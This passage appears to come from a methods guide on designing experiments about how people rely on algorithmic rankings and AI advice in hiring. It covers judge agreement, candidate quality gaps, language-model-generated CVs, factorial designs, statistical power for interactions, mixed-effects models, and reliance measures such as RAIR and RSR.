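| S | 5 (4) | 1 (5) | 1 |
| T | 3 (5) | 2 (4) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Judge 2 is stricter about every candidate, but that doesn't affect ρ. The judges disagree about whether P is better than Q and whether S is better than T. Dropping one candidate from each pair, say Q and T, leaves three that both judges rank in the same order. With more than two judges, the researcher can average ρ over every pair of judges.

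A high correlation may just mean that the candidates were very different. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models score the same applicants. The models' average correlation on candidate quality was above 0.9, although some were much stricter than others. But the correlation fell to 0.27 across 11 versions of one candidate's application that differed only in the cover letter. Something similar is probably true of people, who may easily tell a strong CV from a weak one but disagree about two strong ones.

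### Clear gaps and narrow gaps

The researcher also has to choose how much the candidates should differ in quality. Clear differences let participants detect an error in the ranking, so the researcher can fairly count accepting the error as over-reliance.

When candidates are almost equal in quality, a participant can reasonably disagree with the algorithm even when it is right. An employer would lose little if the participant ranked the third-best candidate above the second-best. But real shortlists contain many such close calls, and an experiment without them may make people look better at supervising algorithms than they are. Dargnies and colleagues paired workers with similar scores because easy choices would have hidden any gender bias. The two workers' scores differed by at most four points on each of the first two tasks, and in half the pairs by at most one. This helps explain why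 managers did only slightly better than chance.

In Fabris and colleagues' experiment, 18% of participants' choices came from the bottom half of the list when candidates varied widely in quality, and 31% when the researchers had designed them to be equally good. This is consistent with people departing from a ranking more readily when the choice between candidates matters little. However, the varied candidates were applying for more skilled jobs, such as project manager, and the equal ones for jobs such as driver, so the type of job may explain part of the difference.

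It is probably best to include pairs of candidates with both small and large gaps in quality in one experiment, provided the researcher reports the results for each gap size separately. An average over easy and hard pairs would depend mostly on how many of each the researcher included.

Some researchers also add a candidate who is obviously unqualified. Wilson and colleagues gave participants four qualified candidates and a fifth whose CV they had written for a different occupation. The AI never recommended the fifth, so anyone who chose him was probably not reading. He also belonged to a third racial group, which helped to disguise the study's purpose by making the comparison between the other two groups less obvious.

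The researchers excluded every trial in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate, leaving 1,955 of 2,300. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it may also remove some of the over-reliance the experiment was meant to measure. Participants had to choose three people, and the AI usually recommended two. Someone who copied the AI without reading and picked the third person at random would have chosen the unqualified candidate a third of the time. Researchers studying over-reliance should therefore report results with and without these trials.

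### CVs written by language models

Language models can write hundreds of CVs in an afternoon, but the CVs may accidentally reveal how strong each candidate is meant to be. Mohammadi and colleagues generated 300 CVs for a real assistant professor vacancy, in four tiers of 75 based on how well the candidates met six requirements. The model wrote longer CVs for stronger candidates. The shortest CV in the top tier had 5,263 characters and the longest in any other tier had 5,243, so sorting by length alone put all 75 top candidates first. An earlier check for near-duplicate CVs had missed this. Participants in an experiment could find the best candidates by choosing the longest CVs, and the researcher would mistake this for good judgement.

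Mohammadi and colleagues then generated a new set in which every CV was supposed to have 700 to 800 words. The correlation between length and tier fell from 0.86 to 0.40. However, counting how often each CV mentioned the publication venues named in the advertisement sorted the tiers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.93. This is partly legitimate because publications were among the job's requirements, but a participant could still do well by counting venue names without understanding them. The researchers recommend sorting any generated collection by two or three simple features, such as length or venue mentions, before trusting it.

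Models also tend to make every candidate sound impressive. Wilson and colleagues used ChatGPT to write work histories, which people rated 3.95 out of 5 on average. This suited their study, which needed equally qualified candidates, but it would be a problem for a study that needs a clearly weak candidate in fifth place.

Having a model grade the CVs as well is risky. Pagan and colleagues found that AI evaluators favoured cover letters written by certain models, and that several favoured their own. In the worst combination, weaker candidates with letters from a favoured model displaced about two of 25 stronger candidates. Researchers should therefore use the same model for every candidate in a ranking and leave the grading to people. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a set of Chinese recruitment tests, divides the work similarly. Two models each wrote half the CVs and checked the other's for realism and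 consistency, while human experts assigned the labels. This cross-checking guards against self-preference, but not against a style both models favour.

Researchers can also base invented CVs more closely on real ones. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025) used donated CVs to decide how many entries each section of an artificial CV should have. To protect privacy, each such calculation had to draw on at least 20 real CVs. Using real CVs this way makes the length and layout more realistic, but someone still has to grade the artificial CVs.

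### Six candidates and two rankings

Suppose a job has six requirements and six candidates, A to F. A meets all six requirements, and each candidate after A meets all but one of the requirements the previous candidate meets, down to F, who meets one. Their grades are therefore 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Judges who don't know the grades put the candidates in the same order. The sound ranking is A B C D E F, and the flawed ranking swaps B and D.

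| Place | Sound ranking (grade) | Flawed ranking (grade) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (6) | A (6) |
| 2 | B (5) | D (3) |
| 3 | C (4) | C (4) |
| 4 | D (3) | B (5) |
| 5 | E (2) | E (2) |
| 6 | F (1) | F (1) |

Six candidates make 15 pairs, and the flawed ranking reverses three of them: B and C, B and D, and C and D. It places D two positions too high and B two positions too low.

Whether the error matters depends on how many candidates the participant interviews. A participant who interviews the top two in the flawed ranking sees A and D but misses B, and interviewing the top three still leaves B out. The top candidate is A under either ranking, and the top four are the same people, so an experiment that asked for one name or four could not detect any harm from following the flawed ranking.

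### When experts disagree about who is best

A recruiter might object that candidates have no correct order. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), three annotators decided whether each of 61 candidates matched a job, and all three agreed on only 25. Their kappa was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers declined to treat any one annotator as correct. Training does not eliminate such disagreement. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports kappas of 0.45 to 0.64 between experts rating conversations for conflict resolution and project management, even after several rounds of calibration.

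This is a good argument against treating one expert's complete ranking as the truth. But a reliance experiment doesn't need a complete ranking, because the researcher can limit scoring to pairs whose order the judges agree on. If judges split over whether E is better than F, the researcher can leave that pair out and still score the three pairs that the flawed ranking reverses. Annotators who can't agree whether a borderline candidate is good enough may still agree that the candidate is better than someone with half the qualifications.

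The researcher should set the rule for agreement before seeing the ratings, and use enough judges that they are unlikely to agree unanimously by chance. Three judges choosing at random will all agree on a quarter of pairs, while six will all agree on about 3%. Unanimous judges can still share a prejudice or value something irrelevant to the work, and only measured performance would show this.

Leaving out disputed pairs also makes the test easier than real recruitment, where people may most want help with close calls. Researchers can keep those pairs without marking any answer as correct. If participants who see E above F mostly prefer E, and participants who see F above E mostly prefer F, the order influenced them, regardless of which candidate is better.

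## Combining treatments in a factorial design

In a factorial design, the researcher crosses two or more factors, which means testing combinations of them in one experiment. A 2 × 2 design has two factors with two levels each, giving four conditions. A natural choice for a study of reliance is to cross explanation (absent or present) with ranking quality (sound or flawed). The researcher can then see whether explanations help people tell a sound ranking from a flawed one.

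Suppose that, without an explanation, people follow the sound ranking 70% of the time and the flawed one 55% of the time. The gap of 15 percentage points measures their discernment. An explanation might change these figures in several ways.

| | Follow the sound ranking | Follow the flawed ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Explanation, first possibility | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
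| Explanation, second possibility | 78% | 40% | 38 points |

In the first case, people follow both rankings 10 points more often, and their discernment doesn't change. In the second, they follow the sound ranking a little more and the flawed one much less.

A factor's main effect is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factor. The explanation's main effect on following is +10 points in the first case and −3.5 in the second, so a researcher who looked only at main effects would probably notice the useless explanation and overlook the helpful one. The quantity of interest in a reliance experiment is the interaction, which is the change in the gap. It is 0 points in the first case and 38 − 15 = 23 in the second. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same distinction in signal detection terms, where following correct advice is a hit and following incorrect advice is a false alarm. People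 who follow more advice regardless of whether it is correct raise both rates.

Counting correct decisions doesn't solve the problem, because accuracy can rise just because people defer more to an algorithm that is usually right. If three-quarters of the rankings are sound, the explanation in the first case raises the share of correct decisions from about 64% to 69% in this way. A similar pattern appeared in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers found no sign that they improved discernment.

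### What an interaction costs

Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects. Suppose *N* people make one decision each, with equal numbers in the four conditions, and the standard deviation of their answers is σ. The explanation's main effect compares two averages, each based on *N*/2 people, so its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is

√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

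The interaction combines four averages, each based on only *N*/4 people:

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large as the main effect's. Detecting an interaction as big as the main effect requires halving that standard error, which takes four times as many people. An interaction half as big takes sixteen times as many. Gelman (2023) explains this derivation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* and points out that "half as big" is an assumption, which suits treatments whose effects are fairly steady across groups.

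The table applies these formulas, assuming that people follow a ranking about 60% of the time, which makes σ about 0.49. It also assumes 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires an effect about 2.8 times its standard error.

| Effect to detect | People needed, one decision each |
|---|---|
| Main effect of 10 points | about 750 |
| Interaction of 10 points | about 3,000 |
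| Interaction of 5 points | about 12,000 |
| Interaction of 23 points | about 570 |

Detecting an explanation that greatly improved discernment would thus take a fairly small sample, but a researcher can't count on an effect that large. If a study has 80% power for a main effect, it has only 10% power for an interaction half the size. Gelman adds that interaction estimates that reach significance in such a study will overstate the true effect more than threefold on average. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%.

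The standard error doubles again, to 8σ/√*N*, for a three-way interaction. A researcher would need to estimate one to test, for example, whether explanations improve discernment less when recruiters are short of time. In the results of Mishra and colleagues, the standard errors roughly doubled at each step, from about 0.07 for main effects to 0.15 for two-way interactions and 0.29 for the three-way interaction.

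Researchers also need to check what their software reports as a main effect. If it codes each factor as 0 or 1, the coefficient for explanations is their effect when every other factor is 0, not their average effect across the other factors. In Mishra and colleagues' model, the coefficient was 0.005 and the average effect was 0.145, so a reader who took the coefficient for the main effect would wrongly conclude that explanations had almost no effect.

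### Bad advice from an algorithm and from a person

An earlier hiring experiment shows how easily researchers can misread an interaction. For *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) recruited 694 French professionals who took part in hiring at their organisations. Participants read an advertisement for a human resources manager and two CVs. One CV matched the advertisement exactly, and the other was clearly less suitable in experience, education, languages and managerial skills. Four experts had reviewed the materials.

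The researchers crossed the source of a recommendation with its consistency, which gave four treatments. The recommendation came from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm from a fictional start-up, HR Predict. The algorithm ranked the two applicants by how well they matched the job. A consistent recommendation favoured the suitable applicant, and an inconsistent one favoured the other. Each participant saw one of the four recommendations or, in a control group, none, then chose the better applicant and scored both out of 10.

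Participants rated their trust in the human expert 0.44 points higher than their trust in the algorithm on a nine-point scale, but their scores for the applicants seemed to follow the algorithm more closely. The table shows how many points higher they scored the suitable applicant.

| Source | Consistent recommendation | Inconsistent recommendation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.63 | −0.20 | 0.83 |
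| Human expert | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

*The control group scored the suitable applicant 0.54 points higher. The figures come from the study's regression estimates.*

The two columns differ for both the algorithm and the human expert, whereas they would be equal if recommendations had no influence. Bad advice from the algorithm reversed the preference, with 55% of participants choosing the less suitable applicant, compared with 40% of those who got the same advice from the human expert and 36% of the control group.

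Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux conclude that the algorithm influenced recruiters more than the expert did, even though recruiters trusted it less. They point out that the algorithm's bad advice moved scores significantly away from the control group's, while the expert's did not. Comparing two significance tests this way is a well-known mistake, because one effect can fall just inside the threshold and a similar one just outside. The methods blog Data Colada lists it among the reasons so many studies seem to find interactions. The proper test is of the interaction, which was 0.38 points with a standard error of 0.234. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.84, so the data are compatible with the algorithm having much more influence than the expert or no more. For 80% power to detect an interaction of 0.38, the researchers would have needed about 1,650 people in the four recommendation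 conditions, and they had 557.

The finding about bad advice is better supported, because the gap between 55% and 40% comes from a direct comparison and is statistically significant. However, everyone judged the same two CVs, and over a third of the control group preferred the "wrong" one, so the right answer was less obvious than the researchers intended. They also pooled the later responses with those of 134 pilot participants, after testing the pilot data for an effect of the recommendations. The study is from 2022, and 63% of its participants had never used an algorithmic hiring tool, so recruiters who use one every week may react differently.

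A later study found less difference between the two sources. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five preregistered experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees. In the first, 370 students each judged 16 CVs, with advice attributed to a colleague or an AI. They made the right decision 73% of the time when the advice was correct and 58% when it was incorrect, with no significant interaction between correctness and source. Students may not behave like recruiters, but the study had the advantage of showing each person both correct and incorrect advice.

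### Who sees which version

Cecil and colleagues used a mixed design, varying the source of the advice between participants and its correctness within participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment with the same structure, in which each participant was in one of three explanation conditions and saw both correct and incorrect AI verdicts.

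Studies of ranking can sensibly vary explanations between participants and ranking quality within participants. People who have read explanations that point to, say, gaps in employment may keep looking for gaps after the explanations disappear. Giving each person only one explanation condition avoids this carry-over, in which one treatment affects behaviour under the next. Ranking quality suits a within-participants factor because each person's answers to sound rankings provide a baseline for their answers to flawed ones. Showing each person both kinds of ranking is also more realistic, since a recruiter who uses a tool for a year will see it succeed and fail.

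No participant should see both the sound and the flawed ranking of the same candidates, because they would recognise the names. Each participant therefore needs a different group of candidates for each ranking, and the researcher has to vary which group gets the flawed one. Cecil and colleagues similarly randomised which CVs came with incorrect advice.

The order of treatments also affects results, because participants get faster with practice and then get tired. Counterbalancing varies the order across participants so that each treatment appears equally often early and late. In a study with two groups of candidates, drivers and engineers, half the participants might see the drivers in a sound ranking and the engineers in a flawed one, while the other half see the reverse. Within each half, some start with the sound ranking and some with the flawed one, which makes four sequences in all.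 A fixed order is sometimes better. In their 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 design, Wilson and colleagues always put the round without AI first so that recommendations couldn't influence it, and randomised the rest.

Counterbalancing spreads practice and fatigue effects evenly across conditions, but it can't remove carry-over that works in only one direction. Suppose people normally follow a sound ranking 70% of the time and a flawed one 55%, but those who have just seen a flawed ranking follow the next sound one only 60% of the time. If half the participants see the sound ranking first, participants follow sound rankings 65% of the time on average, and the measured gap is 10 points instead of 15. The researcher can check for this by comparing only responses to the first ranking each person saw, but this discards half the data.

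Many researchers avoid the problem by keeping each person in one group. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviewed trials of algorithm-assisted decisions and found 189 that randomised by decision-maker. Each person stayed with one treatment in 124 of these trials, and people switched treatments in the other 65. Another 52 trials randomised individual decisions, mostly so that each person made both assisted and unassisted decisions. This design is efficient, but the unassisted decisions may be a poor baseline if the algorithm has already influenced them, as seems to have happened with the dengue diagnoses in von Felten and colleagues' experiment.

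### Ten decisions from one person

It is cheaper to ask each participant for ten decisions than to recruit ten times as many participants, but decisions by one person tend to resemble each other. Someone inclined to defer to algorithms will defer on most cases. The within-person correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. For a between-participants factor, the number of independent decisions that would give the same precision is

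(people × decisions) / (1 + (decisions per person − 1) × ρ)

If 200 people make 10 decisions each and the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.1, the effective sample size is 2,000/1.9, or about 1,053. Even a weak correlation therefore reduces the sample by almost half. Doubling the decisions to 20 per person raises the effective sample size only to about 1,379, and adding more can never raise it past 2,000. Recruiting 400 people for five decisions each would raise it to about 1,429 with the original total of 2,000 decisions.

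The correlation makes estimates of a within-participants factor more precise, because a person's general tendency to defer affects answers to sound and flawed rankings alike and cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. For the same reason, a mixed design needs fewer participants to estimate the interaction between explanation and ranking. If the 200 people each see five sound and five flawed rankings, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times that of the explanation's main effect, instead of twice. This assumes that people differ in how much they defer but not in how well they tell sound rankings from flawed ones. The advantage shrinks if some people are much better at this than others. In simulations, *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found that mixed designs increased power by 75% without adding participants.

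The test materials can cause the same problem. In the used-car experiment, one part of the AI evaluated the photographs and another evaluated the specifications. When the AI's advice was wrong, people overrode it 47% of the time if the two parts disagreed and 31% of the time if they agreed. Each figure rests on about 480 decisions, but those decisions concerned only eight cars. When Mishra and colleagues compared the cars instead of the decisions, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.086). Similarly, an experiment with two flawed rankings and a thousand participants would mainly provide evidence about those two rankings.

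### The mixed-effects logistic model

Researchers usually handle both kinds of resemblance with a mixed-effects logistic model. "Logistic" means that it predicts a yes/no outcome, here whether a person followed the ranking. "Mixed-effects" means that it combines fixed effects, which are the treatments, with random effects, which allow for differences between people and between materials. For person *i* and candidate group *j*, the model is

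log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁*E*ᵢ + β₂*F*ᵢⱼ + β₃*E*ᵢ*F*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

The left side is the log-odds of following, where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that this person follows this ranking. *E*ᵢ is 1 if the person gets explanations and 0 otherwise, and *F*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the person sees the flawed version of the ranking and 0 for the sound one. In words:

- β₀ is the baseline, for a sound ranking without an explanation.
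- β₁ is the effect of an explanation when the ranking is sound.
- β₂ is the effect of a flaw in the ranking when there is no explanation.
- β₃ is the interaction. A negative value means that a flaw reduces following more when people have an explanation.
- *u*ᵢ is how much more or less person *i* follows rankings than the average person.
- *v*ⱼ is how much more or less people follow rankings of candidate group *j* than of an average group.

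Cecil and colleagues included random effects for participants and CVs, and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) included them for clinicians and patient cases. The estimates can show how much results vary between people and between cases. In Mishra and colleagues' model, the odds of a correct decision barely varied between participants but varied a lot between cars, and were about 2.5 times higher for a car one standard deviation easier than average.

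Log-odds can show an interaction where percentages show none. In the first case at the start of this section, the explanation raised following by 10 points for both rankings, but going from 70% to 80% is a bigger step in log-odds than going from 55% to 65%. Ignoring the random effects, β₃ would be about −0.12 in that case and −1.02 in the second. In a large enough study, even −0.12 could be statistically significant, and a reader might mistake it for evidence of better discernment. It is safer to convert the results back into percentages and report the gap in points.

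The sample-size formulas above don't cover every version of this model, so researchers often estimate power by simulation. Pankratz's *Power analysis with mixedpower for linear mixed models (workshop materials)* describes how to do this. The researcher writes down the model, assumes values for the effects and for the variation between people and materials, and generates many artificial datasets. They then analyse these datasets to estimate how often the study would detect the assumed effect.

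### Testing many factors with fewer conditions

Six factors with two levels each make 64 combinations, and a fractional design tests a chosen subset of them. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes ENACT, an experiment on feedback reports for hospitals. It tested six changes to the reports using 32 of the 64 combinations. Only about 20 of the 638 participants were assigned to each combination, but each main effect was estimated by comparing one half of all participants with the other half. The aim was to screen out ineffective changes before testing the rest in real workplaces.

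Running only some of the combinations in a factorial design makes some effects impossible to separate, which statisticians call aliasing or confounding. This happens, for example, when a researcher adds a deadline to the 2 × 2 design and runs only four of the eight combinations.

| Explanation | Ranking | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Sound | Yes |
| Present | Flawed | No |
| Absent | Sound | No |
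| Absent | Flawed | Yes |

If people follow the ranking more often in the two conditions with a deadline, the deadline may have made them defer, or the explanation may have made them more discerning. The researcher can't tell which from these data, even though each factor is present half the time. This design is a particularly poor choice for a study of reliance because it can't isolate the one interaction the researcher cares about.

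Larger fractions can avoid this. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that designs are classified by "resolution", and that main effects and two-way interactions are not confounded with each other at resolution V or higher. ENACT met this standard, since its two-way interactions were confounded only with more complex interactions, which are usually small.

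Researchers who vary many features of a CV can instead use a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between profiles that combine several features. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 1,725 people with hiring experience chose which of two fictitious applicants to interview, from pairs that differed only in the features under study. The design works well for identifying which features matter, but no algorithm ranked the applicants, so a study of reliance would have to add the ranking as another factor.

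### Deciding in advance what to test

A design with four two-level factors has 15 effects to test: four main effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. If none of them is real and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Gelman warns that when the main effect researchers expected doesn't appear, they can easily look for an interaction instead, because there is nearly always another subgroup to try.

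Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting data, the researcher files a dated plan that states the main hypothesis, the sample size, the exclusion rules and the analysis. For a study of discernment, the plan should name the interaction between explanation and ranking as the main test and define what counts as following the ranking. The researcher can still explore other effects if they label them as exploratory in the report.

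If the plan includes several main tests, the researcher also needs to correct for their number. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with three tests each p-value has to be below 0.0167. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. P-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040 would all pass under Holm's method, but only the first would pass under Bonferroni's.

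A preregistered prediction about the direction of an effect also justifies a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in that direction. In the simulations from *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, this increased power by 21%. Mishra and colleagues used one-tailed tests, and their result for explanations and accuracy was significant with p = 0.025, where a two-tailed test would have given about 0.05. But a one-tailed test can't confirm an effect in the opposite direction, however large. A researcher who tests only whether explanations improve discernment would have no planned test to show that they had made it worse.

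## Measuring appropriate reliance on a single recommendation

Researchers have to choose a measure of reliance before preregistering a test of it, and they disagree about which to use even in the simplest case, a yes/no recommendation about one person. In the before-and-after protocol, a recruiter decides whether to interview an applicant, sees the AI's recommendation and may then revise the decision. Suppose a recruiter does this for 100 applicants, and the researcher knows the right answer for each. The recruiter's first decision matches the AI's recommendation for 60 applicants, and both are right about 50 of them. They disagree about the other 40, of whom the AI is right about 24 and the recruiter about 16.

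The recruiter leaves the 60 matching decisions alone and responds to the 40 disagreements as follows.

| | Switches to the AI's answer | Keeps the first answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| AI wrong | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 28 | 12 | 40 |

### Agreement, switching and accuracy

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, here 88 of 100. In 60 of those 88, the recruiter had already made the same choice before seeing any advice, so most of the agreement wasn't caused by the advice.

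The switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, leaves out these coincidences. Here it is 28 of 40, or 70%. But it counts the ten harmful switches in the same way as the 18 useful ones. A recruiter who made all 24 useful switches and only four harmful ones would have the same agreement rate and switch rate, but would be right about 86 applicants rather than 74.

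When the advice is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as how far people shift their answer towards the AI's. If a loan officer first puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 50%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 65%, the weight is 15/30, or 0.5, whether the AI's estimate is good or bad.

Final accuracy does depend on who was right. The recruiter's accuracy rises from 66% to 74% with the AI, but the AI alone was also right 74% of the time, so the employer would have done equally well without the recruiter. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some researchers compare the joint result only with the human's accuracy alone. Here, that comparison would make the AI look like a success and hide the problem.

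Accuracy also doesn't show why people improved. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues call the share of correct final decisions "appropriate reliance". That share was 61.8% among people who saw only the AI's overall verdict and 66.9% among those who also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), so it improved by deferring more to an AI that was usually right. Across the whole experiment, about two-thirds of overrides were mistakes, and following every recommendation would have produced a higher share of correct decisions than any of the four groups achieved.

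Accuracy is still the most common measure. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 used accuracy, eight used agreement rates, and eight used switch rates.

### Three views of the same decisions

The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis compare how three schools of thought label these outcomes. The table adds how many of the recruiter's cases fall in each row.

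| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 |
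| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 50 |

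Ten of the experiments used the traditional view, which ignores the first decision and compares only the final answer with the advice. It is therefore the only one of the three views that works when people see the advice from the start and decide once. But it attributes to the AI mistakes that people would have made anyway. For this recruiter, it gives 20 cases of over-reliance, although the recruiter had already made ten of those mistakes before seeing any advice.

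The appropriateness view counts only the four rows in which the person and the AI initially disagree. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and ten other experiments in the review adopted it. When the person and the AI start with the same answer and the person keeps it, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. If both start out wrong and the person ends up right, Schemmer and colleagues would call that collaboration, not reliance.

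Only two experiments used the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023. Researchers using it assess whether the technology's influence on the person was good or bad. Its labels can confuse readers, since "beneficial over-reliance" means accepting a correction that was right, which most people would consider sensible.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out the two odds ratios that go with this view. The one for automation bias compares the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. With *N* cases in total, the recruiter's figure is

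(10/(*N* − 10)) / (6/(*N* − 6))

This comes to 1.74 for all 100 cases. A value above 1 means that wrong advice did harm more often than the recruiter resisted it. The matching ratio for correct advice, called detrimental algorithmic aversion, compares keeping a wrong answer with accepting the correction. It is 0.29, and a value below 1 is good. Both ratios depend on *N*, so leaving out the 60 cases of initial agreement changes them to 1.89 and 0.22, even though the recruiter's decisions are the same.

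### RAIR and RSR

The appropriateness view has two measures, one for each kind of advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right:

RAIR = switches to correct advice / all such cases = 18/24 = 0.75

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong:

RSR = first answers kept / all such cases = 6/16 = 0.375

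Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge would score 1 on each. This recruiter accepts most corrections but also most bad advice.

RAIR and RSR need to be read together. Someone who ignored the content of the advice and switched at random in 70% of disagreements would have a RAIR of about 0.7 and an RSR of about 0.3. The two would add up to 1, as they would at any other rate of random switching, so a sum above 1 indicates discernment. The recruiter's sum is 1.125, so they followed right advice 12.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice.

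Some published results look different under this check. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Without explanations, RSR was 0.72 and RAIR was 0.30, which add up to about 1. People kept their first answer 72% of the time when it was right and 70% of the time when it was wrong, so they seem to have just been reluctant to switch. The researchers instead took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

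In a second group, the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. RAIR rose to 0.39, a borderline significant increase (p = 0.05), and RSR fell to 0.69, a drop that could easily be chance. Their sum rose by about 7 points, to 1.08. RAIR and RSR each have a standard error of about 3 points in both groups, so the standard error of that rise is roughly 6 points if the figures are independent. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether discernment improved.

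In the study by von Felten and colleagues, the same participants used both disease-screening models. The sum was 1.13 with the balanced model and 0.87 with the model that diagnosed dengue too often. With the dengue-prone model, participants resisted bad advice more often but were worse at telling good advice from bad, because they gave up right answers more often (25%) than they accepted corrections (12%).

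### When the pair beats the AI

RAIR and RSR have no natural threshold for appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count reliance as appropriate only if the human and AI together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

A person who sometimes overrules the AI gains a correct decision each time they rightly keep their own answer and loses one each time they wrongly keep it. If CA is the number of cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right, and IA the number in which it was the other way round, the pair beats the AI when

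RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

For the recruiter, both sides equal 6, so the pair ties with the AI. The recruiter ends up right in 24 of the 40 disagreements, or 60%, the same as if they had always followed the AI. By the same reasoning, the pair beats the person alone when RAIR × CA is greater than (1 − RSR) × IA. For the recruiter, these values are 18 and 10, so the pair does better than the recruiter alone. Both inequalities assume that people don't change answers that already match the AI's.

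Participants who judged hotel reviews had a final accuracy of 54% without highlighted words and 56% with them, neither significantly different from their accuracy before any advice. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time to get enough wrong advice to study.

### Small numbers and different denominators

Each person's RAIR and RSR are calculated from few cases. The recruiter's RSR comes from 16 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.61. Someone who was never initially right when the AI was wrong has no RSR, because the calculation would divide by zero.

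RAIR includes only cases a person first got wrong, so the cases also differ from person to person. Strong recruiters get mostly hard cases wrong, while weak recruiters also get easy ones wrong, where a correction is easier to recognise. Training that improves people's first decisions could therefore lower their RAIR without changing how they treat advice. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing responses to the same applicant across groups, as a mixed-effects model does.

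Researchers calculate "over-reliance rates" with different denominators, so readers comparing the rates need to check which one was used. Raees and Papangelis divide harmful switches by all initial disagreements, which gives 10/40, or 25%, for the recruiter. Dividing by only the cases in which the recruiter was right and the AI wrong gives 62.5%, which is 1 − RSR. Under the traditional view, the recruiter over-relied in 20 of the 26 cases in which the AI was wrong, or 77%. The 25% figure is the hardest to compare across studies because it falls when the AI makes fewer mistakes, even if people are just as likely to accept each one.

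Researchers also measure one error more than the other. In the review, 13 experiments reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance.

### Blaming people for bad luck

All these measures score reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues that it is the wrong standard. In its example, two loan applications have identical details. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, and the loan officer approves both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. On the outcome-graded definition, the officer relied appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, although nothing distinguished the two applications when the officer approved them.

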